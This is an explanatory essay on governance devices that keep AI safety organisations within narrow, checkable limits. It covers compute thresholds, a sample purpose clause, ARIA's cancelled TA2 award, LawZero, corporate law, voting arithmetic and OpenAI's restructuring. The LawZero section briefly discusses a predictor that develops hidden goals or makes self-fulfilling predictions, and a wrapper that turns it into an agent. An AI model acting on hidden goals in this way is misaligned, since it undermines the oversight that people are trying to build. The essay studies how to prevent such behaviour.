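Scher and colleagues faced a similar drafting problem on a larger scale. Their proposed agreement, led by the United States and China, would ban dangerous AI research while leaving people free to use existing AI and to build safe, specialised systems. They define dangerous research by its effects, as research that advances towards superintelligence or that would make the agreement harder to verify. The second kind might include a way to train large models on scattered computers that inspectors could not find.

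A definition by effects requires someone to predict what research will lead to, so the draft adds several features that are easier to apply:

- **Numbers.** A training run above 10²⁴ FLOP (arithmetic operations) would be illegal. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither.
- **Exemptions.** Work on specific applications, such as self-driving cars, could continue.
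- **A list of approved methods.** Inspectors would check that monitored training runs used only methods on the list. A new method would be evidence that someone had done forbidden research.
- **A technical body.** It could revise definitions, such as how many chips count as a cluster that needs monitoring.

Scher and colleagues would allow people to keep up to 16 H100s, a powerful type of AI chip, outside monitored facilities. They calculate that 16 H100s would take about a week to reach 10²² operations and two years to reach 10²⁴. Someone with a small cluster could therefore evade the approval rule fairly easily, but could not easily carry out a banned run. The 16 chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, so hobbyists would rarely exceed the limit by accident.

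Setting the threshold is mostly guesswork, because nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous model. Scher and colleagues therefore chose a low figure, and several well-known models of 2025 were already slightly above it, including DeepSeek-R1, which Scher and colleagues estimate took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train.

Any fixed threshold also becomes less strict over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of capability falls to a third each year. If that continued, in a little over four years a run of 10²² operations would produce a model as capable as one that takes 10²⁴ operations today. The lower threshold would then allow, without approval, models that the upper one was meant to prevent. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing power needed by a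 factor of about 7, equal to nearly two years of progress at the estimated rate. Scher and colleagues conclude that limiting computing power without limiting research on algorithms would not work for long.

The limits on research are less precise than the limits on chips. A discovery about how models learn could help people both build superintelligence and control it, so a ban on research that helps build it would also cover much of the research that helps control it. The approved list avoids disputes over what counts as banned research by excluding everything new, including safety methods that nobody has added yet. Scher and colleagues want the ban to be narrow, but admit that it may have to be fairly broad within AI and later extend to approaches other than today's neural networks.

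An organisation that copies this structure has some advantages over a government. It already knows where its computers are, employs the people whose work it wants to limit, and can see their code. Scher and colleagues' proposal would need inspectors, interviews and whistleblowers to monitor the thousands or tens of thousands of people they think could contribute to the banned research. But governments could punish a violation with sanctions, while an organisation that breaks its own rule faces no penalty unless it has given someone else the power to impose one.

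### Rewriting a vague clause

Suppose a nonprofit's founding document contains this purpose clause:

> The Institute will advance safe AI.

The clause would permit SSI's plan, LawZero's plan or a ban on building anything. "Advance" could mean making AI safer or making safe AI more powerful, and the clause doesn't require anyone to measure either. A director who objected to a project would have no specific limit to cite.

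The version below borrows from MIRI's draft. The figures are only illustrations, and a lawyer would need to adapt it to local law.

> 1. The Institute exists to reduce harm from AI systems, not to make them more capable.
> 2. The Institute, any body it controls and any contractor it pays shall not train a general-purpose AI model using more than 10²³ operations. Successive runs that build on one another count as one. On 1 January each year the limit falls to a third of its previous value, unless the Review Panel publishes evidence that a smaller cut would keep the limit equally strict.
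> 3. The Institute shall not release a modified model, or give it to anyone outside, if it scores more than two percentage points above the original on any test in Schedule A, unless the Review Panel has first approved the release in writing.
> 4. Every licence for the Institute's unpublished methods shall forbid using them to train models for higher general capabilities. The Institute shall not grant exclusive licences.
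> 5. The Institute shall record the computing power used in every training run and give the Panel the records each quarter. The Panel shall publish any breach within 30 days.

The first clause still states a purpose, which a judge or a new director can use to interpret the rest. The other clauses replace the word "safe" with things someone can count or read. A limit is checkable when two people who disagree about AI risk would reach the same answer from the same records.

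Some cases show why the rewritten version needs several clauses. If the Institute uses 10²¹ operations to train another company's free model to flag deceptive answers, the training is far below the limit in clause 2, but clause 3 applies if it also makes the model much better at reasoning. Clause 2 covers a subsidiary that the Institute sets up to train a larger model. It does not cover a company founded by former staff who use what they learned at the Institute, and probably no clause could.

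The annual cut in clause 2 would lower the limit to about 1.2 × 10²¹ operations after four years. If the trend in algorithms held, a run of that size would then produce roughly the same capability as a run of 10²³ operations does now, so the Institute could keep doing the same kind of experiment. To study stronger models, it would have to use models trained by others.

Precise rules also have drawbacks. Staff may design projects to finish just below a threshold, and a two-point rise on one test may be due to chance. Clause 3 would also delay the release of a safety technique that happened to improve reasoning, even where the benefit clearly justified releasing it. The Panel can make exceptions, so how well the clauses limit the work depends heavily on who appoints the Panel and whether managers can replace it or rewrite the clauses.

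### ARIA's offer of £18 million

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder, tried to set such conditions before the organisation existed. ARIA pays for ambitious research that other funders might consider too risky. Its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme aimed to keep frontier AI inside a secure facility and use it to produce narrower systems with mathematical guarantees of safety, for purposes such as running critical infrastructure. Technical Area 2 (TA2) was the machine-learning part of the programme.

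ARIA wanted a single organisation to do all the TA2 research. In spring 2025 it invited teams to apply for a first phase, in which it would fund up to five of them for three and a half months to write full proposals. On 25 June its call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2025), opened the second phase to everyone. The winner would receive £18 million for work from the start of 2026 to the end of 2027.

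ARIA barred for-profit companies from receiving the grant and universities from hosting the work directly, because it did not expect either to meet its standards of governance and security. A company or university could create an affiliated British nonprofit and share its brand, staff or money with it, but the nonprofit needed its own board and legal structure. The board's sole mission would be to ensure that decisions about developing and releasing the technology served humanity.

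The proposal could run to 50 pages, and ARIA allowed up to 40 of them for questions about the organisation and only 10 for the technical ones. Among other things, applicants had to explain:

- which legal form would stop future profit incentives from compromising the mission
- how they would make important features, such as nonprofit status, "as far as possible, immutable"
- how the organisation would choose and replace board members
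- how intellectual property would stay with the organisation and its original mission through any restructuring, spin-off or exclusive licence
- how it would get enough computing power and money without weakening its governance.

They also had to show that other funders had committed at least £3.6 million, or 20% of the grant, on condition that ARIA made the award. This would make the organisation less dependent on ARIA, though it would also give other funders some influence from the start.

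One technical question came close to testing for differential progress. Applicants had to propose a measure for each technical objective and record how well off-the-shelf tools already did on it. They also had to predict how much their own work would change each measure over two years, accounting for general improvements in AI. A team that promised to double a score would have to say how much of the increase would have happened without its work.

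ARIA also expected secrecy. Its earlier notice, *TA2 — Request for Expressions of Interest*, said that much of the research would not be public by default, and that the organisation should probably protect most patentable inventions as trade secrets. Researchers would work in a secure environment to prevent leaks of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and even of most specific ideas for algorithms. By June ARIA had left applicants to propose how to handle intellectual property, but it still required serious protection against leaks. Because the organisation was meant to serve the public but would keep much of its work secret, outsiders would have had to rely heavily on the board.

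ARIA never made the award. It lists the original TA2 as cancelled in a "strategic pivot". The decision came around the time applications closed on 1 October, and programme director David Dalrymple explained it in an interview that ARIA published on 28 November, *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025).

Dalrymple explained that AI had improved faster than he expected. Every frontier model of the previous twelve months had exceeded his predictions, and METR's measurements showed the same trend. He now thought many of the capabilities TA2 was meant to develop would soon arrive by default, so a dedicated team seemed much less valuable. He told colleagues that ARIA would more likely than not choose no winner. ARIA's chief technology officer asked whether they could simply stop, and the chief executive agreed.

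This is ARIA's own account, and Dalrymple gave no sign that the governance conditions had proved impossible to meet. His reason resembles the question ARIA had asked applicants about general progress in AI. It would have been hard to justify spending £18 million on results that other developers were about to produce anyway. The cancellation came before any organisation had to operate under the conditions, so the case provides no evidence about whether they would have worked.

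ARIA dropped the conditions along with the technical plan. It began building a free, open-source toolkit for mathematical proofs about software and other systems, which Dalrymple hoped frontier companies would use to train models that reason better. He called this a win-win because such models would also make the toolkit more useful. According to ARIA's current programme page, "TA2" now refers to applications, and ARIA is spending £22 million on eight cybersecurity projects under that name. Its latest call for such projects is open to industry and universities as well as nonprofits.

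The change is reasonable if the danger lay mainly in the secret machine-learning work, which ARIA no longer funds. ARIA gave a related reason for dropping a later part of the programme. Rapid progress had disproved its hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available, and a secure facility is less useful if anyone can get similar AI elsewhere. Still, within about half a year ARIA went from guarding ideas for algorithms to giving frontier developers training material. A funder that wants its limits to outlast a change of plan has to apply them to all of a programme's funding.

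### LawZero

Bengio was scientific director of Safeguarded AI when ARIA was preparing the TA2 award, and LawZero is similar in several ways to the organisation that ARIA wanted. He launched LawZero as a nonprofit in June 2025 to put safety ahead of commercial aims. In his founding statement, *Introducing LawZero*, he described the Scientist AI, a "completely non-agentic" system without memory that would estimate how likely a statement is to be true given other statements. One use would be as a guardrail on other developers' AI agents. The Scientist AI would estimate the chance that an agent's proposed action would cause harm, and the agent could go ahead only if that chance was low enough.

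LawZero's design principle is a kind of activity limit. On its *Research* page, LawZero divides agency into intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances (a system's means of acting on the world). It wants to increase intelligence while limiting the other two.

LawZero's July 2026 safety case, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda*, describes two ways to limit a system's goals. First, the system learns to separate "someone claimed X" from "X is true", so that it can explain what people write without adopting their aims. Second, training never rewards it for what happens as a result of its answers. For example, publishing a high estimate of a bank's chance of failure could start a run on the bank. A system rewarded whenever its predictions came true could learn to make such self-fulfilling predictions. LawZero's training method is meant to remove that incentive. Its researchers argue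 mathematically that, under stated conditions, such training is extremely unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor.

The argument rests on assumptions that LawZero still proposes to test by experiment. It covers only the risk that the predictor develops hidden goals, not deliberate misuse, honest mistakes or larger agents that someone builds around the predictor. The last gap matters most for a scope limit because a fairly simple program could turn a good predictor into an agent. The program would use the predictor to find which of a hundred possible actions is most likely to achieve some goal, carry out that action and then repeat the process.

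LawZero describes agentic extensions as a current direction of its research. This fits its original plan, since Bengio wrote at the start that he eventually wanted to explore how to design safe agents. "Non-agentic" therefore describes the first system LawZero wants to build and does not limit the organisation. LawZero also expects the Scientist AI to speed up research in fields from medicine to AI safety. A tool that generates good hypotheses about AI safety would probably generate good ones about capabilities too, and LawZero has not explained in these documents how it would prevent that use.

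Many of these decisions will fall to the board. In January 2026 LawZero announced six directors. Maria Eitel, founder of the Nike Foundation, is the chair. The others are Bengio, the historian Yuval Noah Harari, the former California judge Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, the former Rolls-Royce chief executive John Rose, and Valérie Pisano, who runs Mila, the research institute where LawZero began. Stefan Löfven, a former prime minister of Sweden, became the first member of a separate advisory council. The two bodies are supposed to oversee strategy and keep LawZero to its mission. Their priorities for the year included raising money and getting computing power. Bengio told Goldman that the organisation would face difficult decisions about whom to work with, how to share its results, and how to stop them from becoming "a tool of domination".

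These directors have a wide range of experience, and most have no obvious stake in an AI company. But in its announcement, LawZero doesn't set out voting rules, a veto or a list of decisions that the managers must bring to the board, or say who could remove a director. It may have all of these in private bylaws, but outsiders can't use those to hold it accountable.

The question became more urgent as LawZero's funding grew. LawZero had raised a little over US$35 million by August 2025 (Hemmadi, 2025, *Gates Foundation backs Bengio’s LawZero for AI safety research*). In July 2026 it received donated computing resources from NVIDIA, the leading designer of AI chips, which profits when developers train larger models. In September, Canada and Germany committed up to C$300 million. LawZero will open a Berlin office and build dedicated computing infrastructure in Canada with two data-centre companies,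 Hypertec and 5C (Riehl, 2026, *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*).

Governments that fund safety research have their own aims. When the two countries agreed to cooperate on AI in February 2026, the Government of Canada's announcement said they wanted to advance "secure, resilient and sovereign AI capabilities". Canada's AI minister likewise said the grant to LawZero strengthens the country's sovereign AI capacity. LawZero has said that its nonprofit form protects it from market and government pressures, although its current home page mentions only the market. The difference may be just wording, but a nonprofit that gets most of its money from two governments faces a new source of pressure.

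None of this shows that the governments have asked for anything improper. Neither LawZero's public statements nor the news coverage gives the conditions of the grant, such as whether either government can use the Scientist AI for defence, who owns the results, or what happens to the computers if LawZero closes. LawZero could answer many of these questions by publishing the grant agreement and a few clauses of its own. The most useful clauses would probably state what evidence the board must see before anyone connects the predictor to a system that can act, and whether two unconvinced directors could block the connection.

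## Making the limits hard to change

A rule letting two of LawZero's six directors block a decision would offer little protection if the other four could abolish it at the next meeting. Founders can entrench a rule, making it harder to change than the organisation's other rules, by choosing a legal form that restricts later directors, giving an outsider a veto, or requiring a supermajority to change it. These methods work only if a particular person can go to court, or refuse to sign, when managers ignore the rule.

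### Charities and asset locks

A charity has no shareholders, so its directors owe their duties to its purposes. In the United States, usually only the directors and the state attorney general can sue to enforce those duties, according to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*. A funder that cares about a scope limit should therefore also write it into the grant agreement, which the funder can enforce as a contract.

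An attorney general can be a serious enforcer. After long negotiations over OpenAI's restructuring, Delaware's attorney general spoke of an "ongoing duty" to hold the company to its responsibilities, especially on safety (Delaware News, 2025). But an attorney general's office oversees many charities and probably employs few people who can tell whether a training run was safety research, so it particularly needs limits it can check from records.

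Charitable status also protects an organisation's purpose less than founders may assume. Under the Delaware Code's *Amendment of Certificate of Incorporation; Changes in Capital and Capital Stock*, a majority of all the directors of a nonprofit without stock can normally change its purposes by amending its certificate of incorporation, the founding document it files with the state. On a board of nine, five directors could delete a scope limit unless the certificate required more votes or someone else's approval.

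An asset lock stops an organisation from handing its property or profits to private owners. British community interest companies, one of the legal forms that ARIA suggested to applicants, have an asset lock by law, and a public regulator enforces it. The lock would prevent managers from selling a safety institute's model to themselves at a discount. Preventing the institute from training a larger model would require a scope limit, because the institute would still own the result and so would not breach the asset lock.

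### Public benefit status

A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' financial interests. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter also requires them to consider people materially affected by the company's conduct, but gives those people no right to sue. Judges will accept a decision if the directors were informed and had no conflict of interest, unless no one with sound judgement would have approved it.

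Only stockholders who together own at least 2% of the shares can sue over this balance. If the shares trade on a national exchange, the threshold is 2% or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At a private AI company worth $100 billion, the plaintiffs would need $2 billion of stock. If the same company listed its shares, they would need only $2 million, which a few wealthy critics could buy, though they would still have to meet the same demanding test in court.

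The company must report to its stockholders at least every two years on how well it has promoted its purpose. Founders can demand more in the certificate, such as public reports or certification by an outside body. They can also provide that directors who neglect the balance have breached their duty of loyalty. Without such a provision, the Delaware Code does not treat that neglect as a breach of loyalty by directors who have no conflict of interest.

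Delaware used to make it harder for a company to become a public benefit corporation or to stop being one. The Delaware Code's *Certain amendments and mergers; votes required; appraisal rights* (2019) required holders of two-thirds of the outstanding stock to approve either change. The Delaware General Assembly's *House Bill No. 341* (2020), which the governor signed on 16 July 2020, lowered both requirements to an ordinary majority. It did the same for mergers that turn shares in one kind of company into shares in the other. The public benefit subchapter now sets no special voting requirement, so the general rule for amendments applies. The board proposes the change, and holders of more than half the outstanding stock must approve it, along with a majority of any class of stock entitled to its own vote.

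Suppose a company's founders hold 40% of the votes and investors hold 60%. Before the reform, the founders could have blocked an attempt to drop the public purpose, because that required two-thirds of the votes. Now the investors can outvote them once the board has proposed the change.

Founders can still write a two-thirds rule, or a stricter one, into their own certificate. Delaware law protects such a clause by requiring the same higher vote to repeal it. They should do this before they sell much stock, because afterwards they will need the investors' consent.

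Public benefit status can be brief, as it was at xAI, which Elon Musk founded in 2023 as a Nevada benefit corporation. According to The Decoder's *xAI follows OpenAI and Anthropic with benefit corporation structure*, Nevada law required xAI to have an outsider assess its social and environmental commitments every year and to publish a report. MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada*, citing CNBC's reporting from state records, says xAI ended the status in May 2024. Musk was then in a legal dispute with OpenAI, which he accused of betraying its nonprofit mission.

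Delaware's reform did not affect this, since xAI was a Nevada company. Requiring a higher stockholder vote might not have prevented the change either, if Musk and his allies held most of the stock. But a rule requiring several months' public notice would at least have let staff and critics object before the decision was final. As it was, the press reported the change only the following year.

### Guardians, vetoes and penalties

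Founders who don't trust future stockholders can give power to a **mission guardian**, a person or body whose job is to protect the company's stated purpose rather than its investors' returns. The guardian may hold a special share that carries no right to profits but lets it appoint directors or veto certain changes. Delaware law gives the holders of a class of stock a separate vote on any amendment that would weaken that class's rights, so the other stockholders cannot remove the share's powers without the guardian's consent. The certificate should extend the guardian's veto to mergers, which can also end public benefit status, and to the sale or exclusive licensing of the company's main research.

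A trust can hold the special share. The beneficiaries of an ordinary trust can sue trustees who neglect their duties. A trust set up for a purpose has no beneficiaries, so its founder has to name an enforcer, and a court will name one if the founder doesn't. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* points out that stockholders, who reportedly fill this role for Anthropic's trust, might sue trustees who harm the company but would have little reason to sue trustees who allow a profitable risk. A charity with a similar purpose and no stake in the profits would be a better enforcer, provided it can afford a lawsuit.

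Research on companies owned by foundations, which are more common in Europe, has mixed findings on how close a guardian should be to the business. According to the same chapter's summary, some separation between the foundation's directors and the company's managers helps to prevent commercial aims from taking over, but such companies also do well when the foundation's directors think of themselves as owners. A guardian probably needs enough information and staff to understand the company, without depending on its managers for either.

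A veto for a named person is simpler than a trust, and the holder can enforce it if the certificate grants it. But the holder may die, resign, change their mind or take a job with a competitor. The certificate should specify how to choose a successor and should forbid any change the veto covers while the post is vacant. Otherwise managers could make the change by waiting for a vacancy.

Founders also need to check who else has a veto. Venture capital firms usually receive board seats and preferred stock, which often lets them veto major corporate actions (Fan and Nguyen, 2025, *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*). An investor who can veto any amendment could block a new safety limit as easily as a guardian could block the removal of an existing one.

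Some proposals would make abandoning the mission expensive instead of forbidding it. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* discusses low-interest debt that converts into stock if the founders abandon the social mission. The conversion would dilute everyone else's shares, so investors would lose money by pushing the founders to do so. The lender would have a financial reason to enforce the agreement. The contract would have to define abandonment precisely enough for a court to recognise it. The main doubt raised in the chapter is whether enough lenders would accept a low return for the sake of the mission.

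### Two uses of a supermajority

A supermajority rule requires more than half the votes, such as two-thirds or three-quarters. "Changes need 75% of the votes" can describe two arrangements with very different effects on a mission.

One kind of 75% rule requires that share of directors to agree before the organisation can widen its scope, so just over a quarter of them can keep the limit in place. Another lets investors with 75% of the stock dismiss the mission guardian or take away its powers. Anthropic's trust is subject to a rule of this general kind. This second rule limits the guardian's protection, and a guardian whom investors could not remove at all would be more secure.

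The security of a removable guardian depends on who owns the stock. Under the 75% rule, three investors who hold 30%, 25% and 22% can remove the guardian if they agree. Founders and staff who hold 26% can prevent this by voting together. But if the company then issues new shares equal to a tenth of the existing stock and sells them to others, the founders and staff fall to 23.6% and can no longer block removal, even though nobody has voted on the guardian or changed the rule.

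A guardian may become incompetent or start to serve private interests, so there are good reasons to allow removal. Founders could let investors remove a guardian only for stated misconduct that an independent body has confirmed, and require the replacement to have the same powers. Anyone assessing a company's protections should ask for the removal threshold, the list of large stockholders and the rules for issuing new voting stock.

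### Nine directors vote on expansion

Suppose a safety institute has nine directors, and managers propose to drop its ban on training frontier models. If each director independently votes for the proposal with probability one half, there are 2⁹, or 512, equally likely ways for the board to vote. Six directors vote yes in 84 of them, seven in 36, eight in 9, and all nine in 1. If the proposal needs at least six votes, it therefore passes with probability 130/512, or about 0.25.

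The table gives the probability for three thresholds under different assumptions. The last two columns assume that a shared pressure sometimes or always moves the whole board, and is equally likely to push it in either direction.

| Votes needed | Independent, each 50% likely to agree | Independent, each 70% likely to agree | Shared pressure decides half the time | Shared pressure always decides |
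| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 6 | 0.25 | 0.73 | 0.38 | 0.50 |
| 7 | 0.09 | 0.46 | 0.29 | 0.50 |

If directors vote independently and each is as likely to support expansion as to oppose it, raising the threshold from five votes to seven cuts the chance of expansion by more than four-fifths. The higher threshold makes no difference if the same pressure sways every director.

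The last column is extreme, but shared pressure is common in AI companies. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* uses the word "superstakeholders" for staff and suppliers who own equity. Like investors, they gain when the company becomes more valuable, and they can also cripple it by leaving together or cutting off its computing power. OpenAI's board gave in to this kind of pressure in 2023. A nonprofit without equity can face similar pressure when its largest funder threatens to leave. Founders can reduce this pressure by using several funders and suppliers and keeping enough money in reserve to survive the loss of one.

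Managers can also submit the same proposal repeatedly. If they do so every year and the directors' views are independent each time, they have a 77% chance of succeeding at least once in five years under a six-vote rule, and a 38% chance even under a seven-vote rule. Real directors are more consistent than this, but circumstances change, and managers can choose a favourable moment. A ban on resubmitting a failed proposal for two or three years would help.

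Appointments are a slower way to get past the voting threshold. Suppose three of the nine seats fall vacant each year and a faction that wants expansion fills all of them. It has three votes after the first year and six after the second, which is enough under a five-vote or six-vote rule. After the third year it has all nine, so a seven-vote rule delays expansion by a year at most. If only one seat fell vacant each year, the faction would need seven years to get seven votes. Giving different bodies the right to fill different seats would help more, because one faction would have trouble filling them all.

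The rules on board size and attendance also matter. If five of the nine directors can enlarge the board to 15 and fill the new seats, they will have 11 votes, one more than two-thirds of the larger board. If the rule requires two-thirds of the directors *present*, and only five need to attend, four votes are enough. The certificate should state the required number as a share of all seats, and changing the size of the board should require the same vote as widening the scope.

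### The cost of a high threshold

If any change requires six of nine votes, four directors can block it. They can use this power to keep a ban on frontier training, but also to keep a limit that has become too weak. Suppose new research shows that a technique the institute is free to publish could help developers build far more capable models. If five directors want to restrict publication and four do not, publication stays unrestricted.

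International organisations face the same trade-off. *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026), by the research organisation Forethought, describes it in terms from the legal scholars Posner and Sykes. As the required majority rises, decisions become harder to reach, but the majority has less power to exploit those it outvotes. Forethought calls the overview a rough note, written in about 20 hours and partly from conversations with language models. It provides useful examples but not strong evidence about what works.

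The strictest rules it lists usually apply to money, security and changes to an organisation's founding rules. The World Health Organization requires two-thirds of the votes to amend its founding rules, the World Trade Organization three-quarters, and the International Monetary Fund 85%. Votes in the Fund depend on the size of each member's economy, and only the United States has enough to block an amendment alone.

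A change of a few percentage points in a voting threshold can also decide whose support is needed. Under an early rule at Intelsat, an organisation set up to run communications satellites, important decisions needed the support of the United States plus another 12.5% of the votes, which had to include at least some Europeans. After 60 days the extra share fell to 8.5%, and the United States no longer needed European support. A safety organisation that lowers its voting threshold for urgent decisions may remove its most sceptical directors' influence in the same way.

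Forethought also reports a survey in which people who had worked at international organisations thought consensus rules made their organisations worse at solving problems. This is a reason to avoid requiring unanimity. But a country keeps its seat and most of its interests for decades, while a faction can replace a board's directors one by one. Supermajority rules are therefore probably less secure on a board than among countries, unless the appointment rules are strong too.

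Posner and Sykes predict that members with similar interests will choose weaker voting rules. If founding directors do the same, they may leave out a supermajority requirement because they all agree about safety, even though the requirement is meant for a time when their successors disagree.

Some international bodies require separate approval from several groups. In the council of the International Seabed Authority, which oversees deep-sea mining, important decisions need a majority in each group of members as well as two-thirds overall. A safety institute could similarly require votes from a majority of its nine directors and from two members of an outside panel of three. If each voter independently had an even chance of supporting a proposal, it would pass with probability 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25, about the same as under a rule requiring six of the nine directors. But if one pressure won over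 all nine directors and did not affect the panel, the proposal would still have only a 0.5 chance of passing, whereas it would be certain to pass under the six-vote rule.

### An easier vote to narrow than to widen

An organisation can require a supermajority to widen its scope but only an ordinary majority to narrow it. In the publication case, the five worried directors could then impose the restriction at once, but lifting it later would take six votes.

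The difficult part is deciding whether a proposal tightens or loosens the limits. Suppose managers offer to halve the institute's computing limit if the directors also drop the rule against releasing more capable models, and they call the package a tightening. If an ordinary majority can decide how to classify it, five directors who want expansion can vote to classify it as a tightening and then pass it as one.

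A simple test is to compare what the institute may do before and after. If A is the set of projects that the present rules allow and B the set that the proposed rules would allow, the proposal narrows the scope only if every project in B is also in A. If B contains even one project outside A, the proposal widens it. The managers' package fails the test, because it would permit releases that the institute now forbids. The institute in the earlier drafting example could add these clauses to its certificate:

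> Five of the nine directors may narrow the limits. Widening them requires six directors and two of the three members of the Review Panel. A proposal widens the limits if it would permit any project they now forbid. The Panel decides cases of doubt and shall publish its reasons. Directors may split a proposal and vote on its parts separately. Changing this clause, the size of the board, or the rules for appointing directors and Panel members requires the same votes as widening the limits.

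Clause 3 lets the directors accept the lower computing limit without the rest of the package. Clause 4 blocks the methods that a majority willing to wait could otherwise use to change the limits. Delaware law would require the same higher vote to repeal the board's six-vote rule, provided the rule is in the certificate and not only in a board policy.

Some proposals will still be hard to classify. Replacing an old capability test with a better one may let through a few models that the old test would have caught, so it counts as widening under clause 2 even if the new test catches others. The directors would need a large majority for a change that most of them see as an improvement. They can reduce the problem by running both tests for a year. Limits can also widen without a vote. For example, a fixed computing limit allows more capable models as training methods improve. The automatic annual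 cut in the earlier example deals with that more reliably than any voting rule.

The asymmetric rule also creates two problems. Five directors could narrow the institute's scope until it had nothing useful to do, and it would take six to undo the damage. A director might also refuse to support a sensible precaution for fear that nobody could ever lift it. Temporary limits help with both. In the treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues, the head of the technical body could change a computing threshold immediately if waiting would create a security risk. The change would lapse after thirty days unless the governing council approved it, and any council member could veto it. An institute could let five directors impose a restriction for ninety days, or let one director pause a single project for a week, and require a new vote to make either permanent.

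The closest published proposal to a full asymmetric rule is *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), which concerns a possible United States government project to build artificial general intelligence (AI about as capable as people across most intellectual work). Any member of staff could trigger a halt over an imminent and extreme risk, though longer pauses would need more senior approval. Training could resume only if the technical teams gave the board a safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that the risk is acceptable) and a supermajority of the board approved. A supermajority would also have to approve a new model before its first use inside the project. The board could make reversible decisions, such as approving a new evaluation method, by ordinary majority.

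That proposal covers decisions about particular models, not changes to an organisation's permitted work. No AI safety organisation is publicly known to use the asymmetric rule for its own scope, although one may have it in private bylaws. Founders who adopt the rule would have to rely on arithmetic and loose comparisons with other institutions. They should publish the rule and a record of the votes taken under it, so that later founders have better evidence.

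## How the rules have held at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI and Anthropic have tried several of these devices under heavy commercial pressure. OpenAI put a nonprofit in charge of a business, and Anthropic gave a trust the right to elect most of its directors. Both have since rewritten their rules, OpenAI after a boardroom crisis and negotiations with two attorneys general, and Anthropic while preparing to go public.

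### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

OpenAI started as a nonprofit funded by donations. In 2018 it published a charter stating that its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. The charter also commits OpenAI to staying at the cutting edge of AI capabilities, on the grounds that policy and safety advocacy would not be enough. A manager who wants to train a larger model can therefore cite the charter.

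Under one clause of its charter, OpenAI does promise to give up competing with a value-aligned, safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI first, and to start assisting it. OpenAI would work out the details in case-by-case agreements, but it suggests that a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the project succeeding within two years.

People who disagree about AI risk would probably also disagree about when this clause applies. OpenAI decides whether a rival shares its values and how close the rival is to AGI, and no outsider has a clear right to enforce the promise. The clause also assumes that one project is plainly ahead. *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026) cites OpenAI's prediction that AI might be able to fully automate AI research within 18 months. If that is right, several companies may now be within two years of AGI,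 and each can say that it has not fallen behind.

When OpenAI needed more capital than donors would give, it created for-profit subsidiaries under the nonprofit's board. Investors, including Microsoft, agreed to cap their profits at up to 100 times their investment. According to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, OpenAI's website advised investors to think of the money as a kind of donation, and OpenAI promised that licences for AGI would not benefit them. These terms limited how much investors could gain from capability work, but not how much of it OpenAI could do.

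### The dismissal of Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023 the nonprofit's board dismissed OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Investors had no vote, but they pressed for Altman's return, and employees threatened to leave en masse for Microsoft. He was back four days later, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left. Their replacements came mostly from senior positions in government and the technology industry.

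The crisis was partly a defeat of a safety-minded board by commercial interests, as people often describe it, but it was a poor test of a safety veto. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that an independent review found that a breakdown in trust, not concern about AI safety, had prompted the dismissal. One former director said the aim was to make OpenAI better able to achieve its mission, which is compatible with that finding. Nobody knows whether the staff would have revolted if the directors had blocked a particular model and published evidence that it was dangerous.

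The crisis showed that the power to dismiss a chief executive is of little use if the staff will leave too. The employees owned equity whose value depended on the company's survival, and Microsoft was offering them jobs. A board that may have to use this power should tell staff in advance what would make it act and have a credible replacement ready.

### The 2025 restructuring

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation and replaced its capped-profit structure with ordinary stock. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, controls the company through a right to appoint and remove all its directors, which OpenAI confirmed in a memorandum with California's attorney general. The foundation's 26% stake would not be enough to win an ordinary election of directors.

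Delaware's attorney general obtained related conditions. On safety and security questions, the company's directors must consider only the mission, whereas directors of an ordinary public benefit corporation must balance it against stockholders' returns. The company must also follow the charter's principles, so the promise to assist a rival remains in force after the restructuring, though it is no easier to apply. OpenAI must give the attorney general advance notice of significant governance changes.

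Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit tax law, told Stokel-Walker that this settlement protects the mission better than earlier proposals, under which the nonprofit would mainly have made grants and had little control over the business. Her main worry was that many of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, where "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". The foundation also has money at stake. At about the time of the restructuring, the company was worth $500 billion, which made the foundation's 26% stake worth $130 billion. A safety delay that cut the company's value by a tenth would have cost the foundation $13 billion.

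Delaware's conditions addressed the overlap between the two boards by requiring the foundation to have, within a year, at least two directors who are not on the company's board. Two directors can object to a decision but cannot block it unless the foundation's rules require more than a majority for that decision.

The settlement may also change. One person interviewed by Fortune (2026) would not be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to modify the settlement, should the company's structure make it hard to sell shares to the public at a good price. The attorneys general could refuse, which makes their oversight more useful than a clause the directors can amend alone, but future attorneys general may be less interested in AI.

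### The Safety and Security Committee

According to Stokel-Walker, the California memorandum lets the foundation's Safety and Security Committee require changes to safety procedures and halt a model's release, even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. This power is more practical than dismissing the chief executive, because the committee can stop one release without removing managers. An internal advisory group assesses each model's risks and recommends safeguards. Unless the committee intervenes, Altman or someone acting in his place then decides whether the model is safe enough to release.

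The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, sits only on the foundation's board. Paul Christiano, who previously worked on reinforcement learning from human feedback at OpenAI, joined the foundation's board and the committee in September 2026. He attends meetings of the company's board as a non-voting observer. He and Kolter are the two independent directors that Delaware required.

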